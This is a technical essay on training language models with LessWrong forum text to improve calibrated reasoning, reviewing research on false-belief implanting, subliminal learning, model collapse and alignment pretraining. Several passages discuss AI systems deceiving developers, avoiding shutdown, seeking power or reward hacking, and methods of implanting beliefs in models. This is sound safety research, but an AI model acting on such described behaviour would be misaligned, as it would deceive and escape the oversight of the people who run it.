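A rewrite that keeps an author's exact level of confidence also keeps the author's mistakes. Amplification gives extra weight to everything in the corpus, including the community's favourite subjects, slang and shared errors, and rewriting adds the generator's habits. Simple counts reveal some of these faults before training starts, but others appear only when somebody questions the trained model.

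### Prolific authors

Five people wrote almost a tenth of LessWrong's posts, according to the crawl of May 2026:

| Author | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1,048 | 2.3% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 989 | 2.2% |
| Jeff Kaufman | 921 | 2.0% |
| Stuart Armstrong | 811 | 1.8% |
| Katja Grace | 632 | 1.4% |
| All five | 4,401 | 9.6% |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the site's 6,581 post authors wrote that tenth. Comments are less concentrated, and the five most active commenters wrote 58,172 of them, or 6.4%.

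People use the same words for different levels of confidence. If one prolific author uses "probably" to mean 60% confidence and most others use it to mean 80%, the model's use of the word will shift towards that author's. Amplification gives that author's blind spots the same extra weight.

A builder can limit this without deleting anything, by giving prolific authors fewer passes:

passes for an author = the smaller of 20 and (token cap / the author's unique tokens)

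With a cap of 10 million training tokens per author, Yudkowsky's posts would get between five and six passes, since they come to about 1.8 million tokens at the site's average post length. Anyone with fewer than about 290 posts would still get all 20 passes. The five authors' posts together would fall from about 151 million training tokens to 50 million. A loose cap seems better than a strict one because Yudkowsky's essays set many of the norms that make the site worth amplifying.

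A builder can check whether the cap is tight enough by excluding all posts by a few dozen authors from training. If the loss keeps falling on unseen posts by the prolific authors but stops falling on posts by the excluded authors, the model is learning particular people's styles.

### Narrow subjects and local vocabulary

LessWrong's members write mostly about rationality, AI, forecasting, philosophy and cognitive science. A model trained on 20 repetitions of the forum sees very few careful arguments about leases, knitting or football. It could learn to associate doubt with certain subjects, because on this forum the subject of a claim is often about as good a predictor of hedging as the evidence is.

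A builder can test for this with careful writing from other communities. If training on the forum lowers the loss on confidence words in LessWrong posts but not in AskHistorians answers, the model has tied its use of those words to the forum's subjects. As with posts that restate one idea, the remedy is to make fewer passes over crowded subjects and add more text from other communities. The crawl doesn't store subject labels, so the builder would first need a classifier to sort the posts by subject.

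The forum also has its own vocabulary. Members "update" when new evidence changes their minds, "steelman" an opponent by arguing the strongest version of the opposing case, and look for the "crux" that a disagreement depends on. These words name honest habits, but a model could learn the words without the habits and tell someone asking about a rash that it has "updated" on their symptoms. A builder can check for this by counting such words in the model's answers to ordinary questions before and after training on the forum text. If the builder is rephrasing the corpus, they can ask the generator for plain English, so that "I updated towards the lab-leak theory" becomes "this made me think the lab-leak theory more likely". The originals can stay in the mixture so that the model sees both.

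### Confidence notes used as ritual

An "epistemic status" note teaches calibration only if it is informative. When a community expects such notes, some authors will write them out of politeness or as a joke, and "speculative" at the top of a post may then indicate little about how reliable the post is.

A builder can test whether these notes carry information by taking 200 posts that their authors marked as confident and 200 marked as speculative, and having people check one factual claim from each post. If about 80% of the claims hold up in both groups, the notes are mostly ritual, but if the figures are 90% and 65%, the notes carry real information. With these sample sizes, the difference has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the test would detect a large effect but miss a small one. No one seems to have published such a test for LessWrong.

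If the notes are uninformative, repeating them 20 times teaches the model to open with a disclaimer and then write without regard to it. The builder could cut those notes and instead repeat posts whose authors state their doubts next to the relevant claims.

### Whether the stated confidence is accurate

LessWrong's members have tested themselves, though only on trivia. The site's 2014 survey had ten factual questions, such as which planet is densest, and asked respondents how likely each of their answers was to be right. After cleaning, 1,141 sets of answers remained. Adding up each person's probabilities gives the number of correct answers they expected:

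| Group | People | Expected correct | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,141 | 4.79 | 4.40 |
| Had read the site's founding essays | 357 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| Had at least 1,000 points from votes | 127 | 4.98 | 4.83 |

The average respondent was overconfident by about 4 percentage points, or by 5 if misspelt answers count as wrong. Stated confidence was still informative, since accuracy rose by 9.1 points for every 10-point rise in confidence, where perfect calibration would give 10.

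The survey's organiser had first reached a much harsher verdict. On one hard question, people who were certain of their answer were right only 44% of the time, and members looked just as badly underconfident on the easy questions. Other members pointed out that judging one question at a time is misleading. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time and somebody always predicts heads with 80% confidence. They are perfectly calibrated, yet look underconfident on every flip that lands heads and overconfident on every flip that lands tails. Averaging over all the questions avoids this problem, although ten questions is still a small sample. Without the question about the best-selling video game, the high-scoring members' average bias would be at most 0.01 of a question.

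The committed members' better record is weak evidence that the community's norms work. Ties to the community explained less than 1% of the variation in overconfidence, and people who were already careful may have stayed longer. Trivia also differs from the material in the corpus. A respondent guessing the densest planet knows that an answer exists and that somebody will check it, while an author who puts 30% on a theory of consciousness expects neither.

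Metaculus questions are closer to the claims that forum authors argue about, because they concern the future. In March 2023 the site's community prediction, which combines members' forecasts, had an average Brier score of 0.126 over all questions. On questions about AI the average was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Forecasts made a year before the outcome scored 0.145 over all subjects and 0.254 on AI, though only 13 AI questions had run that long.

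These scores depend on both calibration and the difficulty of the questions. Somebody who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25, so the AI questions may just have been harder. Metaculus's analysis, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, reports a score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and concludes that there is too little data to tell whether the community is well calibrated on them.

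A corpus builder should discount even the good scores, because they measure the combined forecast, in which individual errors partly cancel, while the comments in the corpus come from individuals. LessWrong essays rarely contain anything that can be scored, so it is sensible to assume that their numbers are somewhat too high, and that nobody knows by how much on the subjects the forum discusses most.

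### Text about deceptive AI

AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, is one of LessWrong's main subjects. Much of the discussion concerns systems that lie to their developers, hide their aims or behave well only when observed. Contributors write this in good faith, as a warning, but it also gives a model in training many descriptions of how AI systems act. When post-training later casts the model as an AI assistant, its behavior in that role may be based partly on those descriptions.

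An honest-reasoning corpus could therefore defeat its purpose by teaching models to expect AI systems to deceive people, along with teaching them careful prose. Researchers have included such text in pretraining data to test whether models learn this expectation.

A builder could leave posts about misbehaving AI out of the amplified set. They would still appear about once in the generic web text. That would be a large loss, though, because the subject attracts some of the forum's most heavily qualified writing. A compromise is to give these posts one or two passes and everything else the full number. Either way, it is worth asking the finished model how AI systems behave when nobody is watching, and comparing its answers with those of a model trained without the forum.

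### Why a hedge may not protect the model

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that the forum's hedges make its speculation harmless. Even if an author writes "this is only a guess", a model may not learn that the claim was a guess.

They implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a finished assistant model, one claim at a time. For each claim, a generator wrote about 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, research papers and textbook pages, all written as if the claim were true. They fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Then they asked the model about the claim directly, set it tasks in which the claim mattered, and had another model argue against the claim. The trained model mostly treated plausible claims as true, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing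 methane from the air. It accepted absurd claims less firmly, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

In a further experiment, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The model could understand the warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it identified the disclaimer and answered that they were false, but training on them still changed its answers about the claims.

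The apparent standing of the source made no clear difference either. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous or invented ones, or removed them, and the model absorbed the claims about equally well. A LessWrong author's remark that a subject is outside their field may have just as little effect on how well a model absorbs their claims.

Training on chats that each included an instruction to pretend the claim was true did prevent the belief from forming. The model stopped asserting the claim once the instruction was gone. Adding the same instruction to ordinary documents worked only partly. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chats trained the model to play a role without changing how it normally answers.

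#### Speculation repeated twenty times

Repetition could make up for a shortage of documents. With the amount of training held constant, 2,000 documents repeated 20 times instilled belief in the more plausible claims about as well as 40,000 documents used once. For one absurd claim, belief was 80% with the larger set but 50% with the repeated one. Two thousand documents hold about a million tokens, as much as 580 average LessWrong posts, or 1.3% of the site. A popular thesis on the forum might well have that much text supporting it.

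It would be a mistake to conclude that 20 passes over LessWrong will turn its guesses into the model's convictions. The experiment differs from that case in at least three ways:

- The implanted documents made up half of a short fine-tuning run. Twenty passes over LessWrong would be a tiny fraction of a large pretraining run, and other text would contradict many of the forum's claims.
- The warnings stood at the top of documents that otherwise stated the claim flatly. Forum authors often put the doubt inside the sentence, as in "I'd give this 20%", and the model has to predict those words too.
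- Every document supported the claim. On a forum, the replies often attack it. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency between documents was one of the main things that made implanting work, so disagreement should weaken it.

The experiment does undermine reliance on a note at the top of a post. A builder could respond by keeping posts and critical replies in the same training document, and by having the generator repeat the author's doubt next to each speculative claim. Nobody has tested whether this helps, but it follows from the differences just listed. To check for the problem, a builder could take claims to which authors gave a probability of about 20%, ask the trained model about them in plain words, and see whether it presents them as settled.

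Rewriting may be riskier than repetition. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied only how many different prompts had produced them. Using more prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the documents' claim in tasks that touched on it indirectly. The varied formats that might spread honest habits beyond the forum could therefore spread its speculation too.

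#### Bringing the subject up uninvited

The fine-tuned models also tended to mention the implanted subject where it didn't belong. After training on claims about a drug for motor neurone disease, one model offered the drug as an example when asked about careers in health policy. The equivalent here would be an assistant that brings up AI risk when giving advice about pensions.

Mixing in ordinary web text reduced this. Slocum and colleagues reduced it further by putting a short tag before every synthetic document and leaving the tag out of the loss, so that the model saw the tag but didn't learn to produce it. The model apparently learned to raise the subject only after the tag, and it still held the belief when asked.

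Tagging forum posts in this way might fix the same problem, but it is risky for this corpus. The model will keep its habit of hedging when the tag is absent if that habit behaves like a belief. But if it behaves like the tendency to mention a drug, the tag will confine hedging to forum text, which is the outcome a builder most wants to avoid. A small trial with and without the tag, judged on ordinary questions, would show which comparison is more accurate.

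### Habits that pass from the generator to the model

Generated text can have noticeable quirks. The synthetic documents in *Believe It or Not* used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted claim. Those words had probably taught the models, unintentionally, that the claim was surprising.

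A builder can catch this kind of quirk by comparing how often each word and opening phrase occurs in the rewrites and in the originals. Words that express confidence are the most useful to check, since generators tend to remove hedges and reduce differences in style.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger kind of transmission, which they named subliminal learning. They made one model favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to favour owls, although the text never mentioned them. Filtering the numbers didn't prevent this. The effect appeared when both models shared a base model, but generally not when their base models differed.

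If overconfidence can spread in the same way, a developer could remove every overconfident sentence from the rewrites and still pass the trait on. The condition about base models limits this risk in pretraining, because a new model starts from random weights and so shares no starting point with the generator. The risk is greater in midtraining if a developer rephrases the forum with an assistant built from the same base model that the text will train. This is tempting because developers already have their own models available.

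The obvious precaution is to use a generator from another family, but it is better still to use several and assign each document to one of them at random. With four generators, a quirk found in only one affects just a quarter of the rewrites, and the builder can spot it by comparing the four sets. Using several generators does not correct faults they share, such as the drift towards confidence that Belem and colleagues found in most of the generators they studied.

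### Model collapse and the case for keeping the originals

The best-known warning about generated text comes from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who trained a model on text from an earlier model, used the result to generate more text, and repeated this over many rounds. With each round the output drifted further from the human original, and rare kinds of text disappeared first. They called this model collapse. Admissions of error are rare even on the forums that encourage them, so they would be among the first to disappear.

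Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the result depends on throwing the human text away. If each round adds generated text to a pile that still contains the originals, the damage stays limited. A simple example shows why. Suppose a generator learns only one number from its training text, such as the average length of a post, and writes N new posts per round whose lengths scatter around that average with variance σ². The expected squared error in the average after n rounds, counting the first estimate from real posts, is:

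originals replaced each round: n × σ²/N

everything kept: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²/N

If each round's data replaces the previous round's, the error grows without limit. If all the data is kept, the error never exceeds 1.65 times the single-round error, σ²/N, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and moves the average less. After ten rounds, the errors are 10 and 1.55 times σ²/N, respectively. The example covers only random error. If the generator also has a consistent bias, for instance towards confidence, keeping all the data slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

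Rephrasing LessWrong once from the original posts is a single round, so model collapse in the original sense hardly applies. But models can still end up training on earlier models' output without anyone planning it. The model trained on the rewrites may be used to generate the next set, and forum members now write some of their posts with chatbots, so a new crawl already contains generated text. A builder can break this loop by keeping a copy of the forum from before chatbots became common and giving it a fixed share of the forum tokens, perhaps half, however many rewrites are added.

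A fall in rare features is the warning sign, so a builder should count retractions, conceded arguments and unusual ways of expressing doubt in each new version of the corpus and compare the totals with those in the dated copy.

### Bias that grows before other damage shows

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, August 2026) suggests that one round of training on model-written text is enough to strengthen a bias. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies, about 2 million tokens, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, a model was trained on those, and the cycle continued for five rounds.

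They varied both the prompt and the model being trained. In the "seeded" version, the generator continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the other version, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones as examples. In each round, they trained either the previous round's model or a fresh copy. As a control, they trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

To measure bias, they had each model choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician, and compared its accuracy for men and for women. The table gives the typical gap in percentage points (the root mean square over the professions):

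| Extra rounds | Human text only | Seeded, same model | Seeded, fresh model | Examples, same model | Examples, fresh model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

In the control, the model's score on a general knowledge exam dropped from 42% to 35% after four extra rounds of training on human text. With seeded text and the same model throughout, it dropped to 34%, so most of that loss came from training repeatedly on a small, narrow set. The gender gap grew only with generated text. A builder who tested only the combination couldn't have distinguished the harmful effects of repetition from those of generation.

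The trend is less steady than the study's title suggests. In the version with examples and the same model, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to where it began. By then, the model was guessing on the knowledge exam. The gaps for single professions fluctuate widely. On one of the two other bias tests, the score doubled in the seeded version, but on the other, the model's preference for stereotypes showed no clear trend. Neither test has figures for the human-only control. The model was also very small. The strongest evidence comes from the first round, where all four versions had a wider gap than the control.

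Proskurina and colleagues didn't keep whole human biographies in the mixture during the generated rounds, so they didn't test the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Their results do show that fragments of human text weren't enough to stop the gap from growing, even when human openings of 30 tokens made up nearly half of each seeded biography. A fixed share of original text should consist of complete posts with their comments.

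For honest reasoning, the equivalent of the gender gap would be a link between confidence and something other than evidence. For example, forum authors may be slightly too sure of themselves about economics, or may hedge more when they disagree with a well-known member. A generator that picks up such a tendency could exaggerate it in the rewrites. Perplexity, the usual measure of progress, wouldn't reveal this. In the seeded version with the same model, perplexity on the current training text improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gender gap widened. The improvement mainly shows that generated biographies are easy to predict.

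Before the full run, a builder could train two small models for the same number of tokens, one on repeated originals and the other on a mixture of originals and rewrites. Both would then answer questions on different subjects for which the evidence is equally strong. If the second model's confidence varies more from subject to subject than the first's, the generator has made the forum's bias worse.

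## Testing whether the model reasons more honestly

After training on honest-reasoning text, a model may predict forum posts better, which lowers its loss, use more hedges, or state confidence that is closer to how often it is right. Only the last change is better calibration, and the other two can happen without it.

To find out whether amplification worked, a developer has to ask the model questions with known answers and compare its confidence with its accuracy. Lower loss on forum posts and more hedging don't show that the model reasons more honestly. For example, a model trained on LessWrong might tell a user that aspirin "probably" lowers a fever, "though I could be wrong". That answer is worse than a plain yes, because the evidence for aspirin is strong.

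### Two measures of calibration

A tester asks the model for an answer and for the probability that the answer is right. The Brier score then works as it does for forecasts, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

For the expected calibration error, the tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and checks each bin separately:

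expected calibration error = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Lower is better for both. *Future-as-Label* (2026), a study that trains forecasting models on real outcomes, uses ten bins.

As an example, take a model that answers 500 easy questions and gets 90% right, then answers 500 hard ones and gets 60% right. The table shows four ways it could state its confidence:

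| Pattern of confidence | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly overconfident | 95% | 70% | 0.075 | 0.171 |
| Hedges on everything | 70% | 50% | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| Gives one number every time | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.188 |
| Matches its accuracy | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.165 |

Suppose the first row describes the model before training on a forum and the second row describes it afterwards. Its calibration error has doubled, from 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075 to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, and its Brier score is worse. Training would still look successful by a count of hedges, because the model now sounds much humbler.

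The third row shows why a tester shouldn't rely on calibration error alone. A model that states 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score also penalizes confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A tester can also repeatedly pick one right and one wrong answer at random and measure how often the right one has higher confidence, counting ties as half. This ranking score is 50% for the model that always gives the same number and 70% for the other three. The model that hedges on everything still tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so a developer could repair it by raising its numbers. A corpus meant to teach a model when to hedge should increase this score.

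### Changing behaviour with 1% of the training text

A small share of the training documents can change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some of the models, they added generated documents in which an AI system could deceive its developers, avoid being shut down or gain power, but chooses not to. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

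They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intend. On 2,671 scenarios that closely matched the added documents, with about 2,800 documents for each scenario, the documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The share also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 scenarios with no matching documents.

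A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the original model was close to guessing. The documents may have given it a clear preference where it had almost none, which is easier than reversing an existing preference.

#### Early and late insertion

Tice and colleagues also varied when the models trained on the documents. Some trained on them throughout, some only in midtraining, and some only in an extra billion-token stage at the very end, where the documents made up half the text. All the models had the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the scenarios with matching documents. "Filtered" means the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the web text.

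| Web text | When the model saw the documents | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with a prompt to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Never | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Unfiltered | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Unfiltered | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Unfiltered | Final stage only | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Filtered | Never | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
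| Filtered | Throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 | 7.3 |
| Filtered | Midtraining only | 2.3 | 20.4 | 12.6 |
| Filtered | Final stage only | 2.8 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

Before post-training, inserting the documents late always worked better than spreading them throughout, but after post-training the reverse was mostly true. The one clear exception was the filtered model without the prompt, which chose the misaligned action 11.9% of the time with late insertion and 15.6% with early insertion.

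Late insertion is still attractive because it used a tenth as many document tokens, about 500 million instead of 5.5 billion. With the same amount of added text, the final stage did better than midtraining in every column after post-training, though sometimes only slightly. A corpus builder could copy that stage with LessWrong. 500 million tokens is about two and a half passes over the forum, far fewer than it takes for repetition in a mixture to start doing harm.

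#### Documents about misbehaving AI

The same experiment is relevant to the worry that LessWrong's many posts about deceptive AI could teach a model to deceive. When Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI from the web text, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. When they instead added documents about misbehaving AI throughout training, as 1% of the data, the share rose to 51%, but it didn't rise on the scenarios without matching documents.

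After post-training, the model that had seen these extra documents throughout made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. But models that saw the documents only in midtraining or the final stage still made misaligned choices about 45% of the time after post-training.

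A developer who adds a forum's posts late in training therefore has more reason to leave out those about deceptive AI than one who spreads the posts over the whole run. These results also show that testing a model before post-training can mislead, because post-training reversed the effect in one case and only reduced it in another.

#### How much of this applies to a forum

Forum posts may have a weaker effect than these documents. Tice and colleagues also tried stories about well-behaved AI characters, which made up 1% to 2% of midtraining, and found them much less effective. They suggest this is because the other documents resembled the test scenarios and described AI behaviour in nearly every sentence, while much of the stories' text was plot and scenery. A LessWrong post about sleep has a similar problem, because even if it reasons carefully, most of its words are about sleep.

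The lasting effect may also be narrow. Before post-training, the documents lowered the models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality test, but post-training removed most of the effects on personality. The documents also lowered the average score on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition and didn't measure calibration, and their post-training didn't include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

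### When further training removes the effect

In a smaller experiment, much of the effect of added documents disappeared after a few thousand unrelated examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 texts favourable to animal welfare. One version saw documents such as institutional reports, and the other saw questions with compassionate answers. A language model then judged each version's answers to 26 questions, using criteria that included avoiding unwarranted certainty. The scores are percentages:

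| Unrelated training examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents' lead over the pairs fell from 36 points to half a point, which isn't statistically significant. Even the early lead doesn't show that documents are the better format, because they were longer and the model learned from every token in them, but only from the answers in the pairs. It therefore learned from 5.12 million tokens in the documents and 0.19 million in the pairs.

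Oddly, the last column shows that training unrelated to animals raised the score by 11 points. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the cause is a difference in format between the two sets of question-answer data. If they are right, the test partly rewards fuller answers. A test of honest reasoning could have the same flaw, since a judge might score a long answer with caveats as more honest than a short correct one.

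In one experiment, documents claiming that AI assistants naturally care about animals had a larger effect than documents promoting animal welfare without mentioning AI. Forum posts show people rather than AI assistants reasoning carefully, so a model may not connect that behaviour with its own role as an assistant. A corpus builder could test this by generating some documents in which an AI assistant weighs evidence as a careful forum member would.

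In the other experiment, they trained a comparison model on documents about dense cities, generated in the same way. It scored 44.8% on the animal questions, while the animal-welfare model scored 55.7%. This 11-point difference is a better estimate of the subject matter's effect than a comparison with an untrained model, because training on any documents from that pipeline might change how a model answers.

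Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that their results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues, whose effects survived similar post-training. They suggest that the order of training matters, since they added documents to a finished assistant while Tice's team added them before post-training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained a base model on documents, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced its compassion score too. The amount of text may also matter. Even the smallest set of documents Tice's team used held 500 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

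The wider evidence is also mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which the effects of training on documents about a model's values could persist through reinforcement learning, and another in which midtraining effects tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 200 million tokens of generated documents, almost exactly as much text as LessWrong contains. The documents presented reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to score well, as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to keep a model that later learned to reward-hack from behaving badly in other ways, but failed to do so.

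### Doubts that predict errors

The most direct evidence on calibration comes from SYNTH, a corpus that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. According to *It's All Training* (2026), the source passages held about 80 million tokens, less than half as many as LessWrong contains, and the models expanded them to almost 80 billion. Most examples have a question, a reasoning trace that uses special symbols to mark claims as more or less certain, and an answer. In a fifth of the examples built to teach facts, the right response is to refuse, correct the question or hedge.

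The researchers trained four models on SYNTH and asked each one what it knew about 500 of the Wikipedia subjects. Another language model split the answers into separate claims and checked each against the article. They then compared answers whose traces had mostly "certain" symbols with answers whose traces had mostly "uncertain" ones. The table gives the average share of claims that the article supported:

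| Model size | Mostly certain | Mostly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 17% | 17% |
| 321 million | 35% | 25% |
| 594 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion used at a time | 50% | 41% |

Three of the four models were less factual where they marked more doubt. The smallest model's symbols were unrelated to its accuracy, although it made slightly fewer claims when it marked doubt, 10.6 per subject instead of 11.7. The larger models made 15% to 20% fewer claims.

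These percentages make the models look less accurate than they are, because claims that the article doesn't mention appear to be counted as failures. For the largest model, the article supported 46% of all claims, contradicted 10%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest.

The result shows that the symbols carry some information, but it doesn't show that the models are calibrated. The symbol for "uncertain" has no percentage attached, so we can't tell whether a model expresses too much doubt or too little. The differences are also modest. In the 594-million-parameter model the gap is four points, so a user would gain little by trusting the "certain" answers more.

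The largest model also often declined to answer when it lacked the knowledge. Asked about 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles outside its training data, it declined 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the data. When it did answer about the outside subjects, 62% of the claims that the article could confirm or refute were true, compared with 82% for subjects in the data. A similar model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time on the outside subjects, and 81% of such claims were true, probably because its training data covered more of the subjects.

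#### Why generated doubts can be informative

SYNTH's symbols became informative even though they don't record any person's doubts, probably because the generator had a source passage and its symbols could depend on how well that passage answered the question. The warning that invented probabilities teach a model nothing about how confident to be may still apply to a generator that writes a LessWrong-style post without a source. SYNTH therefore supports generating new text with evidence in the prompt, but provides little support for free imitation.

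It isn't clear how much the symbols themselves contributed. When the researchers retrained the 594-million-parameter model without any reasoning traces, its TruthfulQA score fell by 9.1 points and its average on open-ended tests fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, while its multiple-choice average hardly changed. But removing the traces removed both the reasoning steps and the marks of confidence. Separating their effects would require retraining the model on traces with only the marks of confidence deleted.

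The SYNTH models were also trained only on SYNTH, with no post-training, whereas LessWrong would be a tiny part of a large training run followed by post-training.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train calibration directly, by rewarding a model for stating the right level of confidence about questions whose outcomes are known. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, this way. They had language models write questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date, from about 248,000 news articles, and kept 52,183 of the questions.

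More than 40% of the questions selected at an intermediate stage contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting.

#### Choosing the reward

For each question, the model gives an answer and a probability that it is right. Chandak and colleagues first tried rewarding only right answers. This made the model more accurate, but its stated probabilities became so unreliable that it would have scored better by always stating zero. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that this reward treats confident errors and cautious guesses alike, so training can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves.

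A reward adapted from the Brier score fixes this:

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

reward = −q² if the answer is wrong

If the answer has a chance a of being right, the average reward is

a × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − a) × q² = 2aq − q²

The reward reaches its maximum of a² when q equals a, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right.

This reward gives a model little incentive to attempt hard questions. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, the best possible average reward is 0.01, barely above the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. After training on this reward alone, the model answered this way in about 40% of its attempts.

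Chandak and colleagues solved the problem by adding one point for a right answer. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so reporting honest confidence still earns the highest average reward. But the average reward for a guess with a 10% chance of being right rises from 0.01 to 0.11. "Unknown" answers dropped to about 4%.

#### What the model learned

The trained model became more accurate and better calibrated on 302 later questions from news sources that it hadn't trained on. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam). This is stronger evidence of better calibration than any of the document studies provides.

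The model improved on most checks of logical consistency, but it became worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. The reward applies only to the stated probability, so nothing directly pushes the model to choose words that match it. For example, the model could write "this will certainly happen" and then give a probability of 60%.

A developer who mainly wants reliable probabilities has more reason to use this method than to amplify forum text. The final training run took only about 1,000 GPU-hours. Forum text might still teach habits that a reward for accurate confidence doesn't cover, such as giving evidence, describing opposing views fairly and conceding a point. A developer could also combine the methods, using forum text in midtraining and rewarding accurate confidence in post-training.

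### A proposed experiment

None of these studies trained a model on an honest-reasoning forum, so the main question remains open. The experiment proposed here is meant to answer it.

A developer would take one base model with several billion parameters and train four copies on a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens. The copies would differ only in what fills 1% of the stage:

| Version | Contents of the billion tokens |
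|---|---|
| No added text | More generic text |
| Raw repeats | Five passes over LessWrong |
| Rephrased text | One pass over LessWrong and one over each of four rewrites of similar length |
| Hedges removed | About five passes over a copy of LessWrong without its expressions of doubt |

Five passes should be safe, since repeated text in a mixture usually helps more than it hurts up to that point. The rewrites would first have to pass the checks for changes in certainty, or the experiment couldn't separate the effect of rephrasing from the effect of lost hedges.

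The last version is the most important control. It changes "The drug probably helps, but I'd only put 60% on it" to "The drug helps" and keeps the surrounding evidence and arguments the same. If the model trained on this copy is as well calibrated as the one trained on raw repeats, the hedges made no difference, and any improvement came from the forum's arguments or subjects. Models may well fail to learn from some hedges, since *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* notes that they can learn imperfectly from documents with negations.

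A fifth version would help if the developer has the resources for it. It would keep all the hedges but move them at random from one claim to another, so that they no longer match the evidence. If training on the real forum teaches a model to match its doubt to the evidence, that model should be better calibrated than one trained on the shuffled forum. Equal calibration would mean that the model trained on the real forum learned only how often people hedge.

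#### What to measure

The developer should run the same tests before and after post-training, because the effect may shrink, vanish or even reverse:

1. The loss on unseen forum posts and on AskHistorians answers, with a separate figure for the confidence words in each.
2. The number of hedges per 1,000 words in answers to ordinary questions, counted separately for right and wrong answers. More hedges in the wrong answers are a good sign, but more in both could be the style alone.
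3. The Brier score, the expected calibration error and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, on 1,000 factual questions. Half should cover subjects that the forum seldom discusses.
4. Willingness to admit error. After each answer, the tester replies with either a sound objection or a bad one. A model that concedes equally often to both is just agreeable.
5. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, in case the added text does damage.

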